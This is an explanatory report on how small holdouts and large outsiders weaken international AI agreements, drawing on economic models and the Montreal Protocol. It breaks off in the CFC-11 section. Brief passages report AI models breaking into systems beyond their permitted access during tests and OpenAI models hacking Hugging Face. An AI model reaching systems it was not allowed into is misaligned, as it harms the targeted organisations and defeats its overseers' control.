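# Large States and Small Holdouts in International AI Agreements

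## Who stays out of agreements, and where AI talks stand

In international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), governments accept common rules for how companies, laboratories and armies build and use AI systems. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so almost every agreement has outsiders, which can undermine it in two ways. A small state can host projects that others have banned. If twenty rich countries banned the largest AI projects, for example, a country with cheap electricity and no AI industry of its own could lease land to the displaced companies. A great power can refuse the ban. It does not need to attract companies, because the companies, engineers and many of the customers are already there. Other governments considering the ban then have to ask what their own restraint would achieve.

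The sheltering state in this example is a small holdout. Its share of the activity is marginal, but it can host activity that moves away from members. If it earns money that way, it is a haven. The great power is a large outsider, a state that holds a large share of the restricted activity or of the markets members depend on.

### Four ways of staying out

A state that refuses a restriction counts as defecting, whether or not it breaks the law. The simplest way to defect is never to join. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which all but five members promise not to have nuclear weapons, so their arsenals don't violate it. A state can also sign a treaty and stay out by not ratifying it. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1998 but never ratified it, so it was never bound by the protocol's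 limits.

Some treaties also let a member declare, within a fixed period, that a particular rule will not apply to it. Norway did this with the moratorium on commercial whaling, and it still hunts whales while remaining in the International Whaling Commission. A state can also withdraw from a treaty entirely, usually after a period of notice. The NPT requires three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003. A state that leaves keeps any knowledge and equipment it acquired as a member.

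A state can also join an agreement and secretly break it. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but kept running a large secret weapons programme, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. This is probably the worst case for the other members. They can respond to a public refusal by bargaining or by loosening their own commitments, but when a state cheats in secret, they go on restraining themselves fully.

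### Large in one regime, small in another

A state's size here means its influence over the activity being regulated, which has little to do with territory or population. Norway has fewer than six million people but is one of the world's largest commercial whalers. The United States hunts almost no whales commercially, but it counts as large in the whaling regime because whaling countries want to sell fish to American customers. The Netherlands is a minor power in most negotiations but a major one in any negotiation about chips, because it is home to ASML, the only company that sells the most advanced machines for printing them.

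China is large in some parts of AI and small in others. Its companies specialise in cheap open models that anyone may download and run, and American companies have adopted them even though US-led restrictions bar China from the most advanced chips, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). But China's own output of AI computing power is around 4% of the American figure, according to Mahmood's *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026). Mahmood gives no source, so the number should be treated with caution, though China's continued interest in buying American chips is consistent with lower output. China would therefore be a small holdout from a limit on chip manufacture but a very large one from a ban on releasing powerful open models.

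### What governments might restrict

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Computers find these numbers in a training run. They give the model an example, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this with a huge number of examples for weeks or months.

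The computing power used for this is called compute, and engineers count it in chips or in total arithmetic operations (FLOP). If a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), and each chip performs 10^15 operations a second without ever sitting idle, the run uses 10^15 × 10^4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Governments might cap the size of training runs because dangerous abilities can emerge during training, before anyone can misuse them, and because the largest runs use so much electricity and equipment that they are hard to hide. But a cap is a crude measure. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. A finished model also fits on ordinary storage disks, so it can still enter a state that forbids training it on its own soil.

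An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple multiplications at once. Chips are the easiest of these things to police because few firms can make the best ones and they can be counted as they leave the factory. A state might restrict them to slow a rival, as the United States tries to do with China, or to enforce a cap on training runs, since inspectors who know where the chips are also know where a large run could take place.

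Training data are the examples a model learns from, such as text, images, computer code and recordings. People want to restrict them for largely unrelated reasons. Authors want permission or payment, individuals want control over personal information, and security officials may want to keep material on pathogens or hacking away from models. Data are very easy to copy across a border, and a person using the finished model can rarely tell what data it was trained on.

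### Refusal before there is a treaty

At the end of 2026, no treaty limits the size of a training run, so no state can opt out of such a limit, withdraw from it or cheat on it. Governments instead refuse limits at an earlier stage, by declining to negotiate or by negotiating over texts that restrict nothing.

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a 2024 report in which the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles but found no representative global framework to coordinate them. Only a few states take part continuously in the most important of these efforts. Natorski argues that although companies and civil society groups participate, states still set the agenda and decide the commitments, which are mostly soft law that nobody can enforce.

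The US government explicitly rejected global governance of AI at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, led the American delegation, and his remarks covered "the rejection of global governance" in favour of national AI sovereignty, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The summit's declaration suited that view. MeriTalk observed that its signatories stressed voluntary, industry-led measures, whereas the 28 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, from the first such summit, in Britain in 2023, had concentrated on safety and equitable access.

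By late June nearly three dozen countries had signed a further declaration under Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative led by the United States, committing them to favor growth over strict regulation of AI (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). In September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

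### The White House Accord

At home, the US government relies on a promise by companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, who has since resigned. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence", the administration's replacement for the term "artificial intelligence".

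Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should, under the accord, set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that track a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models do not break into technical systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
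3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above.

Recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI prompted the clause about breaking into systems. All three had reported incidents in which their models got into systems they should not have reached during tests.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and its signatories left open whether governments might later turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Mahmood objects that it leaves out autonomous weapons and does not change the commercial incentives driving the race.

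Other gaps matter more for an international restriction. None of the four layers caps compute or puts any data off limits, and no foreign company or government is a party. The layers therefore contain no limit that the United States has already accepted and might extend to other countries.

### China's position and the UN

Chinese officials sound much friendlier to international rules. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussion, within the UN framework, of an international institution to govern AI. President Xi Jinping, beside Trump at the White House in September 2026, spoke of ensuring that AI development is "always under human control". Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that this closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council a day earlier.

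Xi supported discussing an institution, which is not the same as consenting to its inspectors, and his sentence contained no limit that anyone could check. Trump claimed that China shared his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". The two descriptions of China's position can't both be fully right, and each leader had an obvious interest in having his own believed.

In July 2026 China also launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It offered the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partner countries at the Shanghai conference that month. The two numbers may differ because only one includes China.

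Pakistan, a founding member, showed at the Security Council what the group might resist. Its foreign minister wanted to retain human judgment and control over AI, but he also warned against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". Any plan to enforce AI limits by withholding chips would face that objection, because many of the states that would have to join see withholding chips as a harm in itself.

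The most concrete proposals of the year came from companies, at the same Security Council session on 23 September. Amodei suggested starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways for governments to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

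Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, disagreed, arguing that the greater risk is that a handful of companies and countries end up in control. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer, and he said that when his staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese one. Roytburg adds that a few well-funded companies can most easily afford extensive testing and verification. A small state with no such company might stay out of an agreement for that reason alone, without intending to become a haven.

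### Three summits and a fourth to come

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the May visit to Beijing, MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to establish "shared guardrails" for advanced models. The requirements were still unsettled in September. On the morning of his next summit with Xi that month, Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the US Department of Justice.

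At talks in New York in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese vice premier He Lifeng that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI between the two countries. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), though the summit brought no major breakthrough. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

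Such a channel is worth having because it could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't require either side to build anything more slowly.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November dealt with weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that no major operation should begin without a person involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is one side's account, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a person had made a given decision. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions, although loosening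 them had been among Xi's chief requests in September.

The two governments disagree most directly over chips. In a September essay, Amodei argued that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping the chip restrictions, and that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

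Mahmood describes a tougher version of the same strategy. Some American policy hawks want to stretch a lead of six to twelve months to as much as two years before they negotiate. They expect that China would then accept a poor deal to avoid a worse one. He doubts this, because past strategic arms treaties between two powers came when the sides were level. He allows one exception, for a state that decides it cannot win and prefers to lock in its disadvantage, which is the decision the hawks hope to force. His rule also doesn't cover treaties with many members, such as the NPT, which has bound very unequal states for decades. The disagreement therefore depends on whether Chinese leaders would ever conclude that they cannot catch up. Bessent himself said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the American chips they could still get while China builds its own.

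The leaders of the G20, a forum of major economies, meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year there. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026) lists support for "super intelligence" among the themes, under innovation. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the American hosts were stripping down the formal agenda. The two presidents' unfinished business is mostly commercial. They have yet to complete their tariff cuts, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) notes that their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

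## How an outsider weakens a restriction, and why its size matters

An outsider goes on with its own share of the activity that members restrict, and it may also take over some of what they give up. Economists call the takeover leakage and measure it as a fraction:

L = (outsiders' increase) / (members' cut)

If L is the outsiders' increase as a share of the members' cut, the world's total falls by the members' cut × (1 − L). For example, if members cut 50 units and outsiders add 10, L is 0.2 and the total falls by 40. If the work moves to places that do it more wastefully, L can exceed 1, and the total then rises.

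Leakage can happen without bad faith. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett explains that it usually happens through trade. A country that limits pollution raises costs for its own industry, so factories elsewhere gain an advantage and produce more. Barrett writes that leakage can also happen without trade, because once some countries' cuts have made a problem less pressing, others may see less reason to make cuts of their own.

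### The same promise with two different outsiders

Suppose the world's total of some activity is 100 units, and every member of an agreement halves its own. The only outsider is a small holdout with 2 units. Members go from 98 to 49. Some of their companies move to the holdout, which triples its activity from 2 to 6. That adds back only 4 of the 49 units that members cut, so L is about 8% and the total falls by 45.

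If a large outsider starts with 40 units and adds 15 while members go from 60 to 30, L is 0.5 and the total falls by only 15, to 85. The outsider then holds 55 of the 85 units, with no limit on them. It grew by less than 40%, far less than the holdout did, but weakened the restriction much more.

Of the 30-unit gap between a net cut of 45 and one of 15, 19 units come from members having fewer units to halve, and 11 come from leakage. So a large outsider greatly weakens this sort of restriction even if it takes in nobody's business and carries on as before. The small holdout would have to grow from 2 units to 36 to reduce the net cut to 15.

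Whether a small state can absorb the activity that a restriction drives out of other countries depends on what is moving. A bank deposit can change country with some paperwork, so an island can hold far more money than its own economy produces. Steelworks and data centres need land, electricity and equipment, which take a small state years to assemble, if it can get them.

### When one state is enough

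The arithmetic above assumes that only the total matters, which is true of greenhouse gases because a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted. For other dangers, activity in a single place is enough to cause the harm, even if the worldwide total is low.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, drew this distinction for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped provide them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what each person supplied. Hirshleifer pointed out that it can instead equal the smallest contribution, which he called the weakest-link rule. If several landowners on a low island each maintain a stretch of dyke, whether the island floods depends on the lowest stretch. The amount can also equal the largest contribution, as when many laboratories look for a vaccine and one success serves everybody.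 Barrett's *Why cooperate?* has separate chapters on weakest links, the combined efforts of all states, and single best efforts.

Eradicating a disease is the clearest weakest-link case, because a disease that survives anywhere can come back everywhere. According to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, smallpox may have disappeared only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war. Sudan's importance to eradication did not depend on its share of the world economy. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same class, since a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others.

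For a danger like this, the net cut is the wrong measure. Suppose a project that could cause a catastrophe needs 5 units of the activity. The small holdout had 2 units before the restriction, too few to run the project, but has 6 afterward, which is enough. Despite leakage of only 8%, the agreement has given one more state the means to run the project. The large outsider could already run it, and any member that still has at least 5 units can too, unless the agreement also forbids the project itself.

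The threat from an outsider depends on whether it has the equipment, people and knowledge to do the dangerous thing. Its size matters only so far as it helps provide these. A huge country that lacks them is no threat, while a tiny one with a single good laboratory might be.

How much an outsider's size matters depends on the risk that an AI restriction addresses. If the worry is how much work machines take over across the world economy, the total matters. If the worry is a model that could help someone make a pathogen, one developer anywhere is enough to create the danger. Amodei's suggestion to begin with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons addresses the second worry. Nearly every state is exposed, so nearly every state should want the ban, but a single capable state that refused could still defeat it.

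Recent economic models of AI agreements mostly concern capability. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Their choices depend on the capability gap between them, the winner's advantage, the damage from an AI that escapes control and how uncertain the technology is. The model does not include population or national income. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the incentives to sign may depend sensitively on the capability gap, and assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's.

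Capability also changes during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause work on the most advanced AI. The follower normally advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. It has less to learn as the gap narrows, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its lead in months would suggest. But the supply of compute keeps growing during the pause. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes work can reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the other has to react. In one of Gan's worked examples, the two can sustain cooperation only through month 18.9. The exact figure depends on the assumptions, but an agreement would also weaken over time against a small holdout. If a project that needs 5 units today needs 2 in a few years, the holdout can run it without attracting anyone.

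Hirshleifer found that states tend to undersupply public goods less under the weakest-link rule. They supply too little of most public goods because each hopes the others will contribute, but under this rule a state that does less lowers the result to its own level and so harms itself too. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) shows that identical states need no treaty, because each would choose the same level anyway. If states differ, the least interested one sets the level for everyone, and the others gain nothing by doing more. Agreements then fail unless the more interested states pay the reluctant one. With well-designed side payments, even an agreement of all states can hold.

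The smallpox campaign nearly failed even though donors had a strong self-interest in funding it. International aid for it came to about $98 million in all, by the estimates Barrett uses, while the United States alone stood to save about $150 million a year once it could stop vaccinating. Yet voluntary contributions were, in Barrett's word, "miserly", and the poor countries where the disease remained carried two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it at home.

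### Why states leave large agreements

So far the outsiders have been states that never joined. Barrett asked in 1994 how many states would choose to stay in an agreement that nobody can force them to join. His answer was discouraging for problems where the total across all states matters. The derivation needs only school algebra.

In a model with n identical states, each unit that any state cuts is worth 1 to every state (linear benefits). Cutting q units costs a state q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last (quadratic costs). A state acting alone cuts until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to that state, which happens at q = 1. A coalition of k states counts the value to all its members, so each member cuts k units.

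A member of the coalition then gets:

k² + (n − k) − k²/2

The terms are the members' combined cuts, the outsiders' cuts and the member's own costs. If one state leaves, the remaining k − 1 members cut k − 1 units each, while the leaver cuts 1 unit like any other outsider. It gets:

(k − 1)² + (n − k + 1) − 1/2

Staying pays if the first expression is at least as large as the second. This simplifies to k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, which holds only for k between 1 and 3. Three identical states can therefore keep an agreement going, and four cannot. With ten states in the world the numbers look like this:

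| States in the coalition | A member's payoff if it stays | Its payoff if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

If all ten states joined the agreement, each would get 50, compared with 9.5 under no agreement, but any one of them could get 81.5 by leaving while the other nine stayed. A state that leaves a coalition of k members loses 2(k − 1) in benefits, half because it cuts less and half because each remaining member cuts one unit less. It saves (k − 1)(k + 1)/2 in costs, which exceeds the loss when k is greater than 3.

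Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, works through an equivalent case and notes that, oddly, the limit does not depend on the value of a cut or the cost of making it. If the danger were ten times worse, the limit would still be three, because a worse danger raises what members ask of one another as fast as it raises what they gain.

Real agreements often have many more than three members, a mismatch that economists call a paradox. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, includes nearly every country. One explanation is that broad agreements tend to require little. The Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits, committed only 37 countries to reduce emissions, and Canada later withdrew. The number three is also specific to this model. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) used a different model and found that for some problems three countries are too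 many to cooperate fully, while for others even 200 can.

Much depends on how members are assumed to punish a state that leaves. The assumption here is that the others merely adjust their cuts and carry on, which Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-Paradox of Cooperation*, call the weakest implicit punishment. Members could instead threaten to abandon the agreement altogether. That threat is credible between two states, because if one stops cleaning up a shared lake, the other has every reason to stop as well. Barrett argues in his chapter for the task force that the threat becomes less credible as membership grows, because the members who carry it out hurt themselves. Other countries went ahead with Kyoto even after the United States refused it.

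Harstad describes a milder threat that states might actually carry out. If a country stays out, the members sign only a short-term agreement and wait for that country to return. Short-term agreements discourage everyone from investing in clean technology, since a country that has already invested will face tougher demands in the next round of talks. This hurts the outsider too, so more states prefer to join at the start. Members can also punish outsiders through trade. In simulations, climate clubs have many more members when they put tariffs on outsiders' goods.

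Barrett's three-state limit comes from a model with no leakage. Outsiders in the model cut emissions by the same amount whatever the coalition does, and no factories move. If a state that left could also earn money by hosting the activity members had given up, it would have even more reason to leave.

### What changes when states differ in size

Finus and McGinty extended the calculation to states that differ. Suppose that a state twice as large gains twice as much from each unit cut, and can cut twice as much before reaching the same marginal cost. Under their stability condition, a member then stays only if it makes up at least a third of the coalition's total size.

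An agreement between states of size 40 and 20 can hold, but one between states of size 40 and 2 cannot, because the small state leaves. Staying would require it to cut back for the benefit of both, whereas by leaving it can do what suits it while the large state keeps cutting back almost as much as before. The large state can't do the same, because if it stopped cutting back, almost all of the reduction would end.

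Yet inequality can help an agreement hold. Finus and McGinty construct an agreement among ten states that holds without any payments. Two of the states receive 84% of the benefits and can cut far more cheaply than the rest. The other eight together make only about 0.3% of the cuts, so membership costs them almost nothing and they have no reason to leave. Finus and McGinty admit that these numbers are extreme.

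Side payments make the conditions easier to meet. If one state receives 65% of the world's benefit from the restriction, another receives 30% and everybody else shares the last 5%, all of them can stay in, whatever their costs, as long as money can move between them. This is because the two states that benefit most can pay the others enough to stay. Such an agreement needs a state that is both rich and worried about the danger. If a great power doubts the danger and stays out, the restriction no longer covers its activity, and the agreement also loses the money that would have kept smaller states in.

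### Why the last haven costs the most to close

Paying small holdouts one by one can go wrong, as a model from tax policy shows. In *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens*, Elsayyad and Konrad (2010) consider one high-tax country and two havens. The high-tax country represents the OECD, the group of mostly rich states that campaigned against havens. The country's residents own all the capital, which totals 1, and the havens help them hide it from the tax office.

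Some of the money always stays in the home country. Some would go only to one particular haven, perhaps because of its language or legal code, and is called that haven's loyal capital. The rest goes wherever hiding it costs least. The country sets its tax first, and then each haven sets a fee. The fee cannot exceed the tax, because then nobody would hide money there.

Let the highest possible tax be 0.3. The larger haven has 0.2 of loyal capital, the smaller one has 0.1, and another 0.3 is mobile. The remaining 0.4 stays at home.

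1. The larger haven can always ignore the mobile money and charge its loyal clients the full 0.3, which earns it 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.
2. To win the mobile money it must undercut its rival. If it succeeds it serves 0.5 units, so a fee of 0.12 also earns it 0.06. It will never go lower than that.
3. The smaller haven can therefore secure the mobile money by charging just under 0.12. It serves 0.4 units and earns about 0.048.
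4. No fixed pair of fees can last, because each haven would want to shave its fee or give up and charge the maximum. In equilibrium both vary their fees unpredictably between 0.12 and 0.3, and on average they earn exactly 0.06 and 0.048.
5. If one haven closes, its loyal clients bring their money home. The other now has no rival, so it charges 0.3 to its own loyal clients and to all the mobile capital.

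| | Loyal capital | Profit with both open | Profit as the only haven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger haven | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Smaller haven | 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.12 |

Either haven would earn 2.5 times its current profit if the other closed. The country can buy both out most cheaply with a joint offer that pays only if both accept. Neither haven can then hope to be the only one left open, so each accepts its current profit, and the total is 0.06 + 0.048 = 0.108. If the country buys them out one at a time, the first haven still accepts its current profit, but the second demands what it would earn alone. Closing the larger haven first costs 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18, and closing the smaller one first costs 0.048 + 0.15 = 0.198.

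Bringing all the hidden money home raises 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 in tax. The joint offer costs much less than that, but even the cheaper of the two sequences uses up all of it. Residents also lose the low fees that competition gave them, so buying out the havens in sequence leaves the country worse off than leaving both alone. Buying out only the larger haven also leaves it worse off, because the 0.06 raised in tax only covers the cost, and residents pay an extra 0.072 in fees to the haven that is still open.

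Early success is therefore a poor guide to what the rest will cost. Elsayyad and Konrad observed that recent information-sharing agreements had mostly involved smaller havens, and starting with those is the more expensive order. They measure a haven's size by its loyal capital, not its population.

The same thing would probably happen with AI projects, perhaps more sharply. A tax haven can charge a company no more than the tax it would pay elsewhere. An outright ban sets no such limit, so the last state willing to host a forbidden training run could charge nearly everything the run is worth to the company, less the cost of moving there.

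In the model, the country buys havens out and never punishes them, a choice Elsayyad and Konrad make mainly for simplicity. Punishment also costs the punisher something, but that cost need not match the haven's loss, so the total cost could be quite different. The model has a single high-tax country, while the real campaign had dozens that had to agree among themselves, and it assumes that a haven that takes the money stays closed. In the example above, the country must also value a unit of tax revenue at more than twice a unit left with its residents. If it valued revenue less, it would at some point do better to drop its tax to zero, and the havens would then have no tax savings to offer.

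Konrad and Stolper (2016), in *Buckling under pressure*, replace the buy-out with international pressure on a single haven. The haven holds out if enough clients bring it their money, and each client's decision depends on what it expects the others to do. If they all expect the haven to give in, they stay away and it does give in, even where the business could have covered the cost of resisting. Higher taxes in the clients' home countries let the haven withstand more pressure. A haven gives in easily if its fees are very low, because it earns too little to make resisting worthwhile, or very high, because clients then get too little in return for the risk.

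After an earlier crackdown, bank deposits moved to the least cooperative havens, which fits the worry about the last haven. But Konrad and Stolper also point out that more than 100 countries and jurisdictions, including Switzerland, later agreed to exchange tax information automatically. A company thinking of moving a data centre to a haven would, like their investors, have to guess whether its host would give in to pressure, and it could not bring the building home the way investors can transfer money.

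## Trade bans on non-members: the ozone and chemical weapons treaties

A trade ban acts on an outsider's companies, while side payments and diplomatic pressure act on its government. Members refuse to buy what those companies make or to sell them what they need. The best-known trade ban is in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important of these were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, blow plastic foam and propel aerosol sprays. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light.

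### How Article 4 shut out non-members

If members had only cut their own production, a CFC maker could have moved its factory to a non-member and shipped the chemical, or refrigerators filled with it, back to members. Article 4 closed these routes one after the other. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), gives the original wording in *Article 4*.

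1. From 1 January 1990, members stopped importing CFCs from non-members, along with halons, a related group of chemicals for fighting fires.
2. From 1 January 1993, members stopped exporting these chemicals to non-members.
3. Members drew up a list of products containing the chemicals and agreed to stop importing those too, within a year of the list taking effect. The list, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex D* (1991), includes air conditioners, ice machines, most aerosols and portable fire extinguishers. A member could escape this step by objecting to the list.
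4. Members had to decide whether to ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards that a factory had cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible.

Members of the Montreal Protocol also agreed to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members, and to give no new aid, credit or insurance for equipment that would help them make the chemicals.

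The second step was weaker at first. The 1987 text banned exports to non-members only for developing members. Rich members could still sell to non-members, but from 1993 those sales would count against their own limits. The treaty counts a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes and exports 30 has consumed 70. Under the original rule, printed in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989), exports to non-members would no longer be subtracted, so if all 30 tonnes went to non-members, the country would have consumed 100. Each tonne sold to a non-member would have left one tonne less for customers at home. In 1990 members replaced this rule with a ban on all members' exports to non-members, which remains in the Ozone Secretariat's current text.

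Article 4 restricts trade based more on a country's conduct than on its membership. A non-member may trade as if it were a member if it keeps to the limits and submits data to prove it. A member that has not accepted the limits on a newly added chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical.

A small country with no CFC factory had little reason to stay out of the Montreal Protocol. By June 1990 the protocol's 60 members accounted for over 90% of the world's production and consumption of these chemicals, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). A non-member could buy CFCs from the few producers still outside, but any appliance maker it had would lose its main export markets.

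Joining the ozone treaty placed little burden on small developing countries. Under the original text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years. A member with one million people could therefore use up to 300 tonnes a year. From 1993, members could not sell CFCs to non-members, so joining was the surest way for a small importer to keep buying them.

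### Why China and India held out

China and India did not need to import CFCs. In 1989 China had twelve factories making them and India had four (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). Most of the factories' customers were domestic. The two countries used only a small fraction of the world's CFCs, but they had over a third of its population and their demand was growing quickly. A Chinese environment official said the call for modernization was "so irresistible that China will continue to produce these ozone depleting chemicals".

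Large developing countries such as China and India used few CFCs at the time but could have become large users. If they had stayed out of the treaty, they could also have supplied other non-members, and the export ban would have put much less pressure on small importers. The ten-year delay for developing countries did not solve the problem of growth. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could have doubled the CFC production of 1986 even if all four had joined and followed the rules.

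Both governments also thought the bargain unfair. Rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88% of the CFCs. India also worried that it would depend on substitutes whose patents belonged to foreign companies.

Members agreed to their demands in London on 27–29 June 1990 and set up an interim Multilateral Fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. The United States pledged a quarter of the initial sum, about $13.3 million a year. British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher offered at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major consumers joined. The donors thus offered more money to bring in large states in particular.

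The Fund pays developing members' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. These can include converting a factory, buying patents, retraining staff and scrapping equipment early. A committee of seven developing and seven other members runs the Fund. If the committee cannot agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can overrule the other. Members also promised to pass on the best available substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions". The donors did not want to repeat these arrangements for every environmental problem, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8*, which created the Fund, states that it does not prejudge arrangements on other issues.

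At the end of the meeting, the Indian and Chinese delegates each said they would recommend the new text to their governments. China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, according to UNEP's *Status of ratification/accession/acceptance/approval of the agreements* (2004).

Pfluger concludes that money and technology were the dominant reasons, and that the threat of trade sanctions mattered less. In China, funding and the trade threat influenced different companies. Refrigerator makers exported and wanted to keep access to members' markets. Foam makers sold mostly at home, where a trade ban could not affect them, and they switched because the Fund paid. India had few exporters in these industries, and two-thirds of its CFC users were small or informal businesses that the government could hardly find.

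But India got far less money than it had expected. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (1995) put the Fund's contribution by then at just over $10 million, against an expected $2 billion. Two years later, Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* reported $24 million in approvals against an estimated cost of $1.6 billion. Both come from Indian publishers that wanted the Fund to pay more, so their cost estimates may be high. India still stayed in the treaty. Leaving would have exposed it to the trade ban, which by then covered almost the whole world, so the ban may have done more to keep India in than to bring it in.

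The Multilateral Fund is still making payments and has now given $4.5 billion in grants to 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. In 2013 it committed up to $385 million to China alone to end production of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that had replaced CFCs (IISD, 2013). Donors may be growing less willing to pay. Experts estimated in July 2026 that the Fund would need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029, but in November members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

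### CFC-11: cheating inside a large member

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol applies only to trade with non-members, so it cannot be used against a company that breaks the rules inside a member state. The most serious known breach of the protocol was a violation of this kind.

Measurements of the air revealed the illegal production of CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used mainly to blow foam. Only about 2% of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere breaks down each year, so scientists can calculate new emissions from the change in the total. The atmosphere held about 5.7 million tonnes in 2012 and should have lost about 110,000 tonnes a year. If the total fell by only 50,000 tonnes, new emissions must have replaced the other 60,000. Old foam and refrigerators legally leak that much, but the leak should shrink over time.

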